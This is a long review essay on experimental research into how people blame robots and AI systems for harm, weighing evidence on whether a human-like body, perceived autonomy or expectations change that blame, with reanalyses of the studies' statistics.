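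The researchers then removed the mentalistic language and clarified the question about responsibility. The pattern reversed, and people now saw good consequences as more intentional than bad ones, for robots and humans alike, and gave more praise for them. The researchers suggest that without mention of a guilty mind, people fall back on a charitable explanation of what went wrong. Because the question changed along with the stories, it's unclear how much of the reversal came from removing the mentalistic language.

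If they are right, journalists can affect blame too. TVB News' headline called the Urumqi kick an "attack", which implies intent. Some evidence suggests that such information changes how people see even a robot with a face. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports experiments in which emotional information about humanoid robots made them seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in their brains' automatic processing of what they saw.

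Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, used descriptions deliberately, to give a machine more or less agency and more or less experience. Their 625 participants each read about a character called Alice, who was either a human or one of four kinds of machine, and then judged nine incidents, such as Alice digging through an unmarked grave with an excavator. They rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was. Zhang and colleagues then fitted an equation to the ratings, on scales from 0 to 1:

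wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × (harm × intention)

plus a constant. For the human Alice, a was 0.204, b was 0.372 and c was 0.226. For the machines taken together, they were 0.334, 0.216 and 0.158. Take an action of middling harm (0.5). Going from wholly unintended to wholly intended makes it 0.49 points more wrong if a human did it, but only 0.30 points more wrong if a machine did. Harm works the other way round, and counts for more when the agent is a machine.

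When the description gave the machine more agency, people judged it more as they judged the human, giving more weight to intention and less to harm. Describing it as having more experience had no such effect. The study measured judgments of wrongness, not blame, but it adds to Dawtry and Callan's result because agency seems to affect which facts people consider relevant, as well as how harshly they judge. Viewers who see the Urumqi robot as a mere machine would care mostly about how badly the boy was hurt, while those who see agency in it would care more about whether it meant to kick him.

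### A car, a penguin and Sophia

If the body matters little, machines that look nothing like people should sometimes be held as responsible as those that do. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test of this in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They showed a sample of 975 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, the names, pictures and short descriptions of 26 entities, including 14 real AI systems. One measure was *moral agency*, the capacity to do right or wrong, scored from 0 to 100.

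The highest-scoring AI was a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software, at 54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee. It scored slightly but significantly higher than Sophia, a humanoid robot that has a human-like face and can give speeches. Sophia's score did not differ significantly from that of Wysa, a mental-health chatbot whose virtual body is a penguin. The lowest-scoring AI was the Roomba vacuum cleaner, at 23.20, and an adult human scored 94.28.

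This is weaker evidence for the view than it first appears, because only half of the moral-agency score came from asking how far the entity would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The other half came from asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. People may have given the car a high score because cars, unlike vacuum cleaners, kill people.

The results don't follow autonomy very closely either. In the descriptions participants read, the Roomba cleans without human help, while the Tesla drives under human supervision. Participants saw the most agency in Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, yet gave it a fairly low score for moral agency. Across the 14 systems, perceived experience predicted moral agency about as well as perceived agency did, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Jarvis and Alice, where feelings hardly mattered.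 The survey therefore shows that a machine can seem morally responsible without a human-like body, but it doesn't show that autonomy matters instead.

### The body as a clue to autonomy

Those who think the body matters can reasonably reply that people outside experiments rarely get a written list of a robot's abilities. If people guess a robot's autonomy from its body, a human-like body raises blame by making the robot look autonomous, and both views are right.

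Several of the researchers whose results support the autonomy view accept that a human-like body may affect blame indirectly, by leading people to see a mind in the robot. Dawtry and Callan list human-like features, along with independent movement, among the reasons people see agency in robots, and suggest that future studies examine appearance. Kneer and Stuart suggest that people may be readier to blame human-like machines because they ascribe mental traits to them. Van der Woerdt and Haselager argue that theories about how we judge one another should apply to a robot if it either moves by itself or has something like a face. There is also some direct evidence. In a study that Ladak and colleagues cite, people attributed more language and thought to more anthropomorphic robots, and were therefore more willing to punish them.

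The reply also weakens the label experiments, because readers have to imagine what an "autonomous robot" looks like. Stuart and Kneer worry that their participants may have pictured a futuristic, human-like AI, which the name Jarvis and the pronoun "his" probably encouraged. They propose running the same story with a plain AI in a box and with an anthropomorphic one.

If a robot's body affects blame mainly as a clue to its autonomy, the body's influence should depend on what else people know. It should be strongest for a stranger watching a clip online, and much weaker for a juror who has heard an engineer explain the control system. The body should also mislead people most when the clue is false, as it was with the remotely controlled Robovie. Researchers could test this by telling people plainly what was controlling the robot and then varying its body. If the human-like version still drew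 more blame, the body would have to affect blame in some way besides making the robot look autonomous.

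## The view that the body changes the standard the robot is held to

A robot's body could also affect blame by changing what people think the robot ought to do. Suppose a park's robot attendant sees a toddler climbing a railing. It can grab her, which will bruise her arm, or stay still and risk her falling. People may expect a machine-like robot to do whatever prevents the most harm, and expect a human-like one to share a person's reluctance to hurt a child. If so, they would blame the machine-like robot more for staying still and the human-like one more for grabbing her.

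Averaging can hide an effect like this. If a human-like body adds ten points of blame when the robot acts and removes ten when it stands by, the body seems to make no difference overall. Hinds and colleagues mixed several kinds of mishap, so their finding that Chip's covering made no difference to blame doesn't rule out such an effect. To test the view, researchers have to vary both the robot's choice and its body. The view explains less about the Urumqi kick, where nobody thinks the robot was choosing between two harms.

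### The runaway mine train

The view grew out of a comparison between robots and humans that did not vary the robot's body. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people in total, using a version of the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. Four miners are stuck in a coal mine train that has lost its brakes and will hit a wall, killing them, unless it is switched to a side track. There it would slow down safely but kill a miner who is working in a noise-blocking headset. Someone inspecting the rails, a repairman for some participants and an advanced repair robot for others, either throws the switch or leaves it alone.

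People blamed the man considerably more for throwing the switch than for leaving it alone. They blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it as for throwing it, according to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. Experiments have more consistently found that people blame a robot for standing by more than they blame a human for standing by. Results have varied on whether people also blame a robot more for standing by than for acting, so researchers go a little too far when they shorten the finding, as they often do, to "people blame humans for acting and robots for not acting".

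People judge robots and humans differently, but the difference is small. Scheutz and Malle later summarised a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants, in which the average effect size was 0.25. Participants judged the two differently only when the robot or human did nothing.

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) provides the best evidence that this isn't limited to Americans. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had found no difference, but its methods did not closely match those of the American studies. For the 2021 paper, the researchers checked the Japanese translation of the story by having it translated back into English. In their first experiment, 503 Japanese adults blamed the robot and the man about equally for throwing the switch (36.3 and 38.3), but blamed the robot more for leaving it (30.4 against 22.0).

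The second experiment took place in both countries at once, with 811 Japanese students and 518 American adults. Here the only way to stop the train was to open a chute and drop a load onto the track, along with a worker who would die. The researchers left out anyone who refused to treat the robot as a moral agent, for instance because it only follows its programming. About 19% of the Japanese participants and 25% of the Americans who read about a robot took that position. The average blame from everyone else was:

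| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chute | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Left it closed | 14.3 | 23.7 |

The pattern did not differ significantly between the countries, though the American sample was too small to show the pattern reliably by itself. In this experiment people blamed the robot much more for acting than for standing by, as they did the human, but they gave the robot less credit for holding back.

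### A different rule or less sympathy

The evidence that these results arise because people hold robots to a different norm, as the subtitle of the 2015 paper claims (*People Apply Different Moral Norms to Human and Robot Agents*), has weakened since. Before telling participants what the agent did, Komatsu and colleagues asked whether opening the chute would be morally permissible. Among the Japanese, 50.6% said it would be for a robot and 39.7% for a human. Among the Americans, the figures were close, at 54.8% and 56.8%. Komatsu and colleagues also reanalysed the first experiment from 2015. In that sample of 127 Americans, 73.5% said the robot was permitted to throw the switch and 65.4% said the man was, a gap that could easily be chance (p = .36).

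Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people may blame a man less for freezing when he has to kill one person to save four because they understand why he would. They find it harder to imagine why a robot would freeze, so they don't make the same allowance for it. In the path model, this is a difference in how people see the agent's reasons, and the norm could be the same for both.

Defenders of the different-norm explanation have a good reply, which is that the researchers asked whether an agent *may* open the chute when they should have asked whether it *must*. Someone could think that both the man and the robot are allowed to open it but only the robot is obliged to, and would then blame only the robot for doing nothing. Komatsu and colleagues looked separately at participants who had called opening the chute permissible and then learned that the agent had left it closed. They treated these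 people as having seen a norm broken, although declining to do something that is merely allowed breaks no norm. In that group, the robot got nearly 17 points more blame than the human in both countries.

Both explanations imply that people will blame a human-like robot less for standing by than a mechanical-looking one, either because it seems bound by human rules or because its hesitation is easier to understand. An experiment that found this would support the view that the body matters, but it would not show which explanation is right.

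### One description and two drawings

The experiments that people cite as evidence of the body's effect are the three in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, which Malle and Scheutz published with two colleagues in 2016. They retold the mine story, this time with a drawing of the agent as a stationary AI system, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot or a human repairman. The text about the two robots was identical. Participants rated blame on a slider from none at all to the most possible.

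In Experiment 1, half of the 633 participants read a version that drew attention to the victim by saying that the agent might "direct the train toward the single miner". In that half, the results for the human and the mechanical robot did not differ. The other half read neutral wording about switching the train. They blamed the man 20.1 points more for acting than for standing by (47.9 against 27.8), but blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points less for acting (24.0 against 31.4). They blamed the humanoid robot more for acting, as they did the man, but by a smaller margin of 10.3 points.

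Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot to sacrifice one person for several, but only if it looks mechanical. They thought the mechanical drawing might make people think of a rational machine that doesn't feel guilt or care about its reputation. Their companion paper, *Inevitable Psychological Mechanisms Triggered by Robot Appearance* (2016), called the result a "reversal" of moral judgments. Later authors have tended to repeat the result as established fact. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021), for example, describes mechanical-looking robots as the only agents that got more blame for inaction than for action.

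The experiment did not establish this, because the reversal depends on a difference between the two robots, and that difference was not significant when Malle and Scheutz compared them directly (p = .11). They based their conclusion on two other comparisons, in which the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human (p = .014) and the humanoid did not (p > .21).

Those two results don't show that the robots differ from each other. The humanoid's extra blame for acting was 9.8 points below the human's and 17.7 points above the mechanical robot's, and the experiment was too small to distinguish either gap from chance. Only the 27.5-point gap between the human and the mechanical robot was large enough to distinguish.

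### How many people the comparison needed

The gap between the robots was 7.4 + 10.3 = 17.7 points, but it would have needed to be about 22 points to count as significant. The threshold follows from the paper's F value of 2.54. For a comparison of this kind, F equals (gap ÷ *standard error*)², where the standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the study with new people. The standard error is therefore 17.7 ÷ √2.54, or about 11 points, and a gap counts as significant when it is about twice its standard error.

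Experiment 1 had about 40 people in each group, such as those who saw the humanoid throw the switch under the neutral wording. With groups that small, it had roughly one chance in three of detecting a gap of 17.7 points, even if that was the true size. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance, which requires the true gap to be about 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error would therefore have to fall from 11.1 points to about 6.3. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, this would take (11.1 ÷ 6.3)², or about 3.1 times as many people, a little over 120 per group.

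The larger body of work on robots and humans suggests that a similar number of people is needed. If people judged a humanoid exactly as they judge a human, the gap between the two robots would be as big as the usual gap between a human and a robot. Detecting the average effect of 0.25 that Scheutz and Malle found takes about 125 people in each of the four groups. If people treat a humanoid only partly like a human, which seems more likely, the effect is smaller and the groups must be larger. An effect half the size would require groups four times as large.

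So many participants were needed partly because their ratings varied greatly. In Experiment 1, 35.5% of participants refused to blame an artificial agent, and they often set the slider to zero.

### Two attempts to repeat it

Malle and Scheutz repeated the experiment with 941 people and slightly different sets of pictures, but did not replicate the original result. This time, people blamed all the artificial agents, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for standing by, just as they did the human. The researchers reported the failure in full and said they could not explain it.

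Experiment 3 had 423 participants, used only the neutral wording, and replaced the switch with a chute. Participants who read the story without a picture blamed the man much more for acting than for standing by (53.0 against 22.3), but blamed the robot equally for either choice (26.4). The paper reports p = .031 for this difference between the man and the robot, which seems to be one-sided. The two-sided value is about .06. Participants who saw pictures again blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for standing by, but its difference from the human was not significant (p = .08). The humanoid's pattern again did not differ significantly from the human's, and the paper does not compare the two robots directly.

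The table shows how many more points of blame the human and the mechanical robot received for acting than for standing by, in the conditions with pictures:

| | Human | Mechanical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.1 | −7.4 |
| Experiment 2 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Experiment 3 | 17.7 | −5.1 |

People judged the human much the same way in each experiment, but their judgments of the mechanical robot varied by some 20 points, so a single experiment is a poor guide to how people see it. Malle and Scheutz take some confidence from the overall pattern across the three experiments, which does lean toward their view. But the experiment with the most participants supports their view least, and none of the three showed a significant difference between the two robots.

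The AI system is another problem for this view. Malle and Scheutz meant their four agents to form a scale from machine to human, with the AI at the machine end. If people judge an agent by machine standards because it looks less human, they should have treated the AI most like a machine. Instead, their blame for it resembled their blame for the human. Malle and Scheutz suggest that most people have no clear picture of an AI and fall back on their general sense of right and wrong. That may be so, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it allows almost any pattern to fit the theory.

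If the humanoid drawing changed how people assigned blame, it doesn't seem to have done so by making the robot look cleverer. In Experiment 1, people rated the two robots about equally on intelligence, trustworthiness, reliability and how well co-workers would like them. In Experiment 3, the picture participants saw made no difference to how much agency or experience they credited robots with, though the questions were about robots in general. The results also give little support to the simpler idea that a human-like body raises the total amount of blame. With a single picture, the mechanical robot got somewhat less blame than the human overall (27.8 against 38.7, p = .054), but this difference disappeared when people who refused to blame robots were left out. With five pictures there was no such difference.

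Komatsu and colleagues later gave people a story without illustrations, then showed those who had read about a robot six robot pictures and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. The answers were unrelated to how much blame people had given. This is indirect evidence against the view, since if the view were right, people who imagined a more human-looking robot should have judged it more like a human. The evidence isn't strong, because people may not remember what they pictured, or may not have pictured anything until they were asked.

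### Creepy robots and their decisions

In 2021 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in Finland studied how moral judgments are affected by the *uncanny valley*, the unease that many people feel at a robot that looks nearly but not quite human. They showed people stories in which an agent either sacrificed someone to save others or refused to. Beside each story was the face of a man or of one of three robots: Honda's ASIMO, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, and Sonny's face blended with a human one. In two studies, with 150 and 398 participants, people rated the decisions of the two uncanny robots, Sonny and the blended face, as less moral than those of the man and ASIMO, whichever choice the robot had made.

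The study is better evidence about the effect of creepiness than about the effect of human-like bodies in general. ASIMO is also a humanoid, with a head, arms and legs, and people did not mark its decisions down. The study also doesn't support the idea that appearance changes *which* choice people condemn, since people marked down the uncanny robots' decisions whichever choice the robots made.

The follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), found that the effect of a robot's appearance depended on whether it chose to sacrifice someone. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. Each of the 624 participants saw a full-body photograph of a man or one of four real robots, then rated how moral the agent's decisions were in several dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the agent sacrificed someone, people rated the two creepiest robots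 0.36 points lower than the man (p = .05). When the agent refused, they rated the creepy robots higher than the man and the most pleasant robot.

This looks like the kind of effect Malle and Scheutz were trying to find, but it is a poor match. One of the two creepy robots was an extremely human-looking android and the other was very mechanical, so they did not share human-likeness. The mechanical one's sacrifices also got the lowest ratings of any agent's, whereas in the mine story people had been unusually tolerant of a mechanical robot that sacrificed someone. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* attributes the contradiction to differences between the dilemmas. In the Finnish stories the agent is directly involved in the killing, as when someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop a train, while in the mine it only throws a switch. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by varying the dilemma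 and the robot's body together.

The effect was also small. Going by the published statistics, whether the agent sacrificed someone or refused accounted for about 36 times as much of the variation in ratings as the combined effect of appearance and choice. Differences in how much mind people saw in each agent did not explain the pattern, which was nearly unchanged after adjusting for them. Adjusting for how creepy people found each agent removed the pattern for sacrifices but not for refusals.

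Participants in the Finnish studies rated how moral a decision was, not how much blame the robot deserved for it. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that the two measures often agree, but they didn't in Malle and Scheutz's 2016 experiments. Participants there also judged whether the agent's choice was morally wrong, and those judgments did not reliably differ between the human and the mechanical robot, even in the experiment where blame did. A robot's creepiness could therefore make its decision seem worse without making people blame the robot more.

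In a second study in the same paper, 221 people at a public library in Espoo saw faces ranging from a computer-generated human to a robot, with two blends in between. The face made no significant difference to their ratings. The researchers had expected this, because the pictures had not produced an uncanny valley in earlier work. They add that artists' drawings of robots do not seem to work in this kind of research, while photographs do, citing unpublished data and a personal communication from Malle. If that is right, it counts against the 2016 result, because all the robots in those experiments were drawings.

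## The view that human-likeness softens blame

The robots that people judged more harshly in the Finnish studies were creepy, but companies usually try to make human-like machines pleasant. If they succeed, people may excuse such a machine more readily than a plain one. People who think a robot is competent may doubt that it caused an accident or assume that it did all it could, and those who have grown fond of it may make allowances for it, much as people seem to do for the repairman who can't bring himself to throw the switch.

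### A car called Iris

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), a driving-simulator study of 100 people. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers named it Iris, referred to it as female and gave it a recorded human voice. Iris had no human-like body, so the study did not test the effect of one.

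After a six-minute drive, participants rated from 0 to 10 how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. The ordinary car averaged 2.63, the unnamed self-driving car 5.86 and Iris 7.30. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out in front of them on a rural highway and hit the right side of their car. The researchers had designed the crash to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

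Participants then rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company behind it were. They also imagined the same crash in the real world and rated how strongly they felt that the car should be destroyed and its engineer and the company punished. Waytz and colleagues combined these six answers into a single blame score, on which zero is roughly the average participant's score. The ordinary car scored −0.60, the unnamed self-driving car 0.47 and Iris 0.11. The difference between the two self-driving cars was 0.44 standard deviations (p = .03).

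The researchers had predicted this. When two parties might be responsible for a failure, people tend to blame whichever seems less competent, and Iris seemed more competent than the unnamed car. Kawai and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why players in their money game held a clever-seeming robot less responsible.

The result is weaker evidence about blaming a machine than it looks, because the score combines ratings of the car with ratings of its makers, and responsibility with punishment. Participants might have blamed Iris as much as the unnamed car but been more lenient toward the company. The voice also changed more than how human the car seemed. Iris explained the car's features and described what was about to happen, which would make almost any car seem competent. In the unnamed car, the experimenter did this instead.

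Autonomy also had a larger effect than the name and voice. The unnamed self-driving car received 1.07 more points of blame than the ordinary car, while Iris received 0.36 fewer than the unnamed car, offsetting about a third of the increase. There is little sign that affection explains this reduction, since participants did not like Iris significantly more than the unnamed car (p = .55).

Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test what happens when the participant's own car causes the crash, because the other driver was clearly at fault.

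### One star, two stars, three stars

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less…*, Gall and Stanton (2024) also found that people blamed a human-like machine less, but only under some conditions. Their 31 Australian participants played a simple air-traffic game, guiding aircraft past a danger zone to a landing strip while an AI teammate recommended routes. Every participant held a two-star rank, while the teammate had one, two or three stars, making it a subordinate, a peer or a superior.

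This experiment also used pictures instead of a robot. The human-like teammates were pictures of men in army-green shirts marked "AI", with a synthetic Australian-accented voice that greeted the player before each mission. The machine-like teammates were pictures of machines with no voice. All six teammates gave equally reliable advice. Each participant played 24 missions, four with each teammate. Some missions were harder because they had more aircraft. The aircraft were either drones carrying supplies or passenger jets.

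After each mission, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they held their partner responsible for errors and blamed it for problems. Gall and Stanton took both questions from Hinds and colleagues' experiment with Chip. On the hard missions, averaging over the two kinds of aircraft, blame on the teammate was:

| | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate (one star) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Peer (two stars) | 3.8 | 3.5 |
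| Superior (three stars) | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Human-likeness significantly reduced blame only for the subordinate, by 0.73 points. Most of that reduction came from the missions with passenger jets, where the human-like subordinate scored 2.74 for blame and the machine-like one 3.92. Human-like peers and superiors got slightly more blame than machine-like ones, but not significantly. Averaged over all missions and ranks, human-like teammates scored 3.25 and machine-like ones 3.14, so looking human did not reduce blame in general.

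Even the effect for subordinates is uncertain. After each mission, Gall and Stanton asked whether the teammate had seemed like a leader or a follower, to check whether the stars had conveyed rank. The six averages all fell between 3.75 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale, so the stars apparently didn't affect these ratings. Gall and Stanton think participants were by then basing their answers on how the mission had gone. At least one participant did notice rank, explaining their blame with "Expected more from 3-star agents". But the three men also had different hair and eyes, and with so few participants, people may simply have liked the one-star man's face.

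The results for trust fit the view better. Participants accepted only about a fifth of the recommendations, but the odds of accepting one were about 32% lower when it came from a machine-like teammate than when it came from a human-like one. The analysis treated 8,195 decisions by 31 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. More trust also did not always come with less blame, since participants trusted human-like superiors more than machine-like ones and, if anything, blamed them more.

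### Angry customers

Marketing researchers have run many experiments on machines that fail customers, and people often react worse when the machine is human-like. The most thorough work is *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies of customer-service chatbots.

In one experiment, about 200 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Some read a version designed to make them angry, in which the delivery was late and customer service passed them from one person to another. Everyone then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a cartoon face and wrote in the first person. The chat ended without a clear solution. Angry customers gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain system 2.58. Customers who weren't angry rated the two about equally. In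 a parallel experiment, sad customers rated Jamie higher (2.53 against 1.90).

Crolic and colleagues attribute this to higher expectations. In a later experiment, people about to meet Jamie expected more of it than others did of the plain system (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7). Afterwards, the two groups rated the systems equally effective, so Jamie had fallen further short of expectations. Angry people are quick to hold others responsible, and on this account they punish the shortfall.

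Two other experiments, both with angry customers, support this explanation. In one, customers rated the company about the same with or without Jamie when the chatbot solved their problem. When it didn't, they rated the company 4.28 out of 7 after dealing with Jamie and 5.06 after dealing with the plain system. In the other, some customers first read a warning that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. Without the warning, customers again rated the company lower after dealing with Jamie (3.90 against 4.63). With it, the ratings were about the same (4.32 against 4.25).

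These studies measured satisfaction with the chat, opinion of the company and willingness to buy from it, but despite the paper's title, none measured how much people blamed the bot. A customer who gives Jamie two stars may think the company was foolish to put a chatbot there at all.

Huang and Lo (2025), in *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures*, asked 396 people, mainly in China, to imagine a hotel check-in that went wrong. The receptionist was pictured as a woman, a humanoid robot or a non-humanoid robot. In some versions the service was poor: the queue was long, and the receptionist was listless and called the guest "Mr" instead of "Ms", or the reverse. In others, the booked room was unavailable. The more human the receptionist, the less people forgave the poor service and the more dissatisfied they were, but this did not happen when the room was unavailable. The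 type of receptionist explained only about 4% of the variation in forgiveness for the poor service, and because that figure includes the woman, it doesn't show how much the two robots differed.

Similarly, *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, an earlier set of experiments, found that people expect more warmth, but no more competence, from humanoid robots than from other robots. It also found that people are more dissatisfied when a humanoid delivers a service badly. However, a humanoid could make up for the failure with a sincere apology or an explanation, while a non-humanoid robot could not.

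### Customers who forgive

Consumer research is mixed on whether people react more harshly when a human-like machine fails. In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues report three experiments, with 641 people in total, in which a human, a human-like chatbot or a plain chatbot failed to handle a restaurant reservation or a doctor's appointment. People most wanted to avoid the brand after the plain chatbot's failure, less after the human-like chatbot's, and least after the human's. A human-like chatbot that made friendly conversation did less damage than one that kept to the task.

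The customers in these experiments were in a different situation from those in Crolic and colleagues' experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Crolic and colleagues found harm from human-likeness only among people who were already angry when the chat began. Kuanr and colleagues studied failures caused by the agent itself, and they attribute the damage to distress rather than anger. Sad customers also preferred Jamie, so a human-like manner may comfort people who are upset and irritate people who want someone held responsible for their trouble.

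Yam, Bigman and colleagues (*Robots at Work*, 2021) studied guests at the world's first hotel staffed by robots, and then ran a laboratory experiment with a service robot. In both, a robot's mistakes lowered satisfaction less among people who thought it could feel. Seeing agency in the robot did not have this effect. This is the clearest evidence that sympathy can soften reactions to a robot, but it seems to conflict with the money game, where players who thought Sota could feel tended to hold it *more* responsible. However, Yam and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than blame, and a guest can be satisfied with a hotel and still think that the robot made the mistake.

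Fewer of these studies asked who was responsible. *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?* reports two experiments in which customers held the firm more responsible for a failure when its agent was less human-like, and the more they blamed the firm, the less they forgave. So a human-like robot may soften blame for the company that uses it, but it may not soften blame for the robot. Huang and Lo describe a 2023 study by Cheng in which people were more inclined to see the robot itself as the cause of a failure when it was more human-like, and forgave it less for that reason.

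### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether there was anyone else to blame. The other driver hit Iris, and in the air-traffic game either the player or the teammate could make a mission go wrong. In such cases, as in the money game, seeming competent can help the machine. When the mistake is the machine's own, as when Jamie fails to answer the question or a receptionist gets a guest's gender wrong, seeming competent or considerate doesn't help and may count against it.

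The unavailable room in Huang and Lo's experiment fits this reading, since guests have little reason to think the receptionist gave the room away. Huang and Lo, however, prefer the explanation that not getting what you paid for feels unfair whoever is at the desk.

Another, less convincing explanation is that people are more lenient toward a machine they work alongside. Iris and the air-traffic agents were on the participant's side, whereas a chatbot is a stranger. But Chip was also a teammate, and students blamed it no less when it had its human-like covering. The human-like superiors in the air-traffic game were teammates too.

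Expectations explain more of the findings. A one-star badge may work like the warning that Jamie is just a bot, letting people enjoy a human-like partner without counting on it. Three stars lead people to expect more from a human-like agent than it can deliver. Iris also raised expectations, but the crash was unavoidable, so participants had no reason to feel let down.

But researchers don't agree on what a human-like appearance leads people to expect. People expected Jamie to be more effective, but *To Err Is Human(-oid)* found that a humanoid body raised expectations of warmth but not competence. Huang and Lo also cite a 2023 study in which customers expected better performance from non-humanoid robots. In a 2016 experiment by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, described by Gall and Stanton, people at first trusted a plain computer more than a human-like helper, but their trust in the human-like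 helper fell less when its advice was poor.

These findings are compatible if a voice or a name suggests intelligence while a body mostly suggests kindness, though nobody has tested that directly. If that is right, a humanoid waiter that drops a tray might get some sympathy, but one that shoves a customer aside might get less sympathy than a trolley would. The kick in Urumqi is much more like the shove, because the robot's foot plainly did the harm, the boy was not its teammate, and viewers who expect something with arms and legs to be careful around children have more reason to feel let down. No participant in these experiments judged a machine that had really hurt someone.

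## Does the body have an effect when nothing else changes?

The four views disagree most clearly when two robots do the same harm in the same way but one looks more like a person. One view predicts more blame for the humanlike robot, another predicts less, a third predicts more or less depending on what the robot did, and the fourth predicts no difference among people who know what was controlling it. Testing these predictions requires a study that changes only the body, and few studies come close.

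### Three pictures of Grace

Isguzar's (2020) master's thesis at Leiden University, *How Much Do You Blame a Robot That Harms Someone?*, used a story about a laboratory assistant called Grace, who makes coffee for a visiting friend and stirs in some white powder. Every participant read the same text, but with one of three pictures. They saw the small humanoid robot NAO, the robot Sophia, who has a realistic face, or a human whose face Isguzar had edited into Sophia's picture to keep the two images alike. Participants rated Grace's blame from 0 to 10.

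In the first experiment, 102 people from the researcher's network judged an accident and then a failed poisoning. In the accident, Grace trusts a wrong label and the friend dies. In the second experiment, 180 people in the US and UK judged the same accident and then a successful poisoning. The picture made no significant overall difference in either experiment (p = .47 and .36). When Grace meant to poison the friend, blame rose from NAO to Sophia to the human. This trend was equally weak in both experiments (a correlation of about 0.17, or 3% of the variation in blame) and was significant only in the larger sample (p = .027).

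Isguzar presents the trend as some evidence that people blame a robot more when it looks more human. But the trend includes the human, so it could appear even if people blamed the two robots equally and only blamed the human more. Participants often proposed sending Sophia to court or jail, but mostly proposed switching NAO off or reprogramming it, so some may not have realised that Sophia was a robot. One participant gave NAO 10 for the accident and 0 for the murder, and Isguzar kept those scores, which slightly lower NAO's average for deliberate harm. The study is also a master's thesis, which gets less outside checking than a journal article, so it adds only slightly to the case that a robot's body affects blame.

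NAO is a humanoid, so the thesis can't show how people would judge a robot without a human-like body. But Isguzar describes a 2016 study by Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, who blended pictures in steps from a mechanical robot to a human-like robot to a human. People saw barely more mind in the human-like robot than in the mechanical one, and perceived mind climbed only once a face was about half human. If blame follows the same pattern, most humanoids now on sale would get little extra blame for their faces, and only very realistic androids would get much more.

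### A partner who might be a dog

In *Who Is to Blame?*, Matsui and Koike (2021) isolated the effect of appearance more cleanly, though with characters on a screen instead of robots. Their 319 Japanese participants played an online guessing game with a partner that looked like a human, a robot, a dog or an angel, or that had no visible form. All five partners had the same synthetic voice. The player and the partner each had to identify a sound, such as a falling key or coin. The game was supposed to end if either of them got it wrong, but the researchers had set it to end after three rounds whatever the player chose. The partner then announced that one of the two had made a mistake.

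Players rated their own responsibility and the partner's from 0 to 100, and the two ratings did not have to add up to 100. Ratings of the partner's responsibility did not differ significantly between the five versions, but players rated their own responsibility lower when the partner looked like a robot than when it looked like an angel (p = .002).

Hinds and colleagues had also found that a partner's looks affected how responsible people felt but not how much they blamed the partner. But people in their experiment felt less responsible with the human-like partner, while people in Matsui and Koike's felt less responsible with the robot-like one, so the two results don't show a consistent pattern. Matsui and Koike also recruited each group through a separate online task, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Losing a guessing game is also much less serious than being injured.

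### What else changed

In both of these studies, little changed except the machine's looks, and blame on the machine hardly moved. Where blame has moved, something else has usually changed too. The study furthest from a test of the body is Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, which used software with no body. In one experiment, an AI decided the order of COVID-19 vaccinations at a university. Some participants read that it was called Tay, a tall man of 30 who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*, while others read only that it was an AI. People saw more mind in the AI with the biography (3.03 against 2.31 out of 7), and across Joo's experiments they blamed an AI more when they saw more mind in it. But a biography like Tay's more or less prompts readers to imagine a person, which a pair of metal arms doesn't do.

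The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Study | How the machine became human-like | What else changed | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinds and colleagues | Live robot in two coverings | Clothes and hair | No significant change |
| Malle and Scheutz | Drawings of two robots | Nothing | No significant difference between the robots |
| Isguzar | Pictures of two robots and a human | Kind of agent, for the human | No significant overall change |
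| Matsui and Koike | Characters on a screen | Kind of creature | No significant change |
| Kawai and colleagues | Live robot, compared with a tablet and a woman | Speech and movement | No significant change in responsibility |
| Kahn and colleagues | Live robot, compared with a vending machine | Nearly everything | Higher |
| Joo | Written name, age, height and hobbies | An invitation to imagine a person | Higher |
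| Dawtry and Callan | The label "autonomous robot" | Suggested autonomy | Slightly higher |
| Waytz and colleagues | Name, gender and voice for a car | The car explained itself | Lower, in a score that included its makers |
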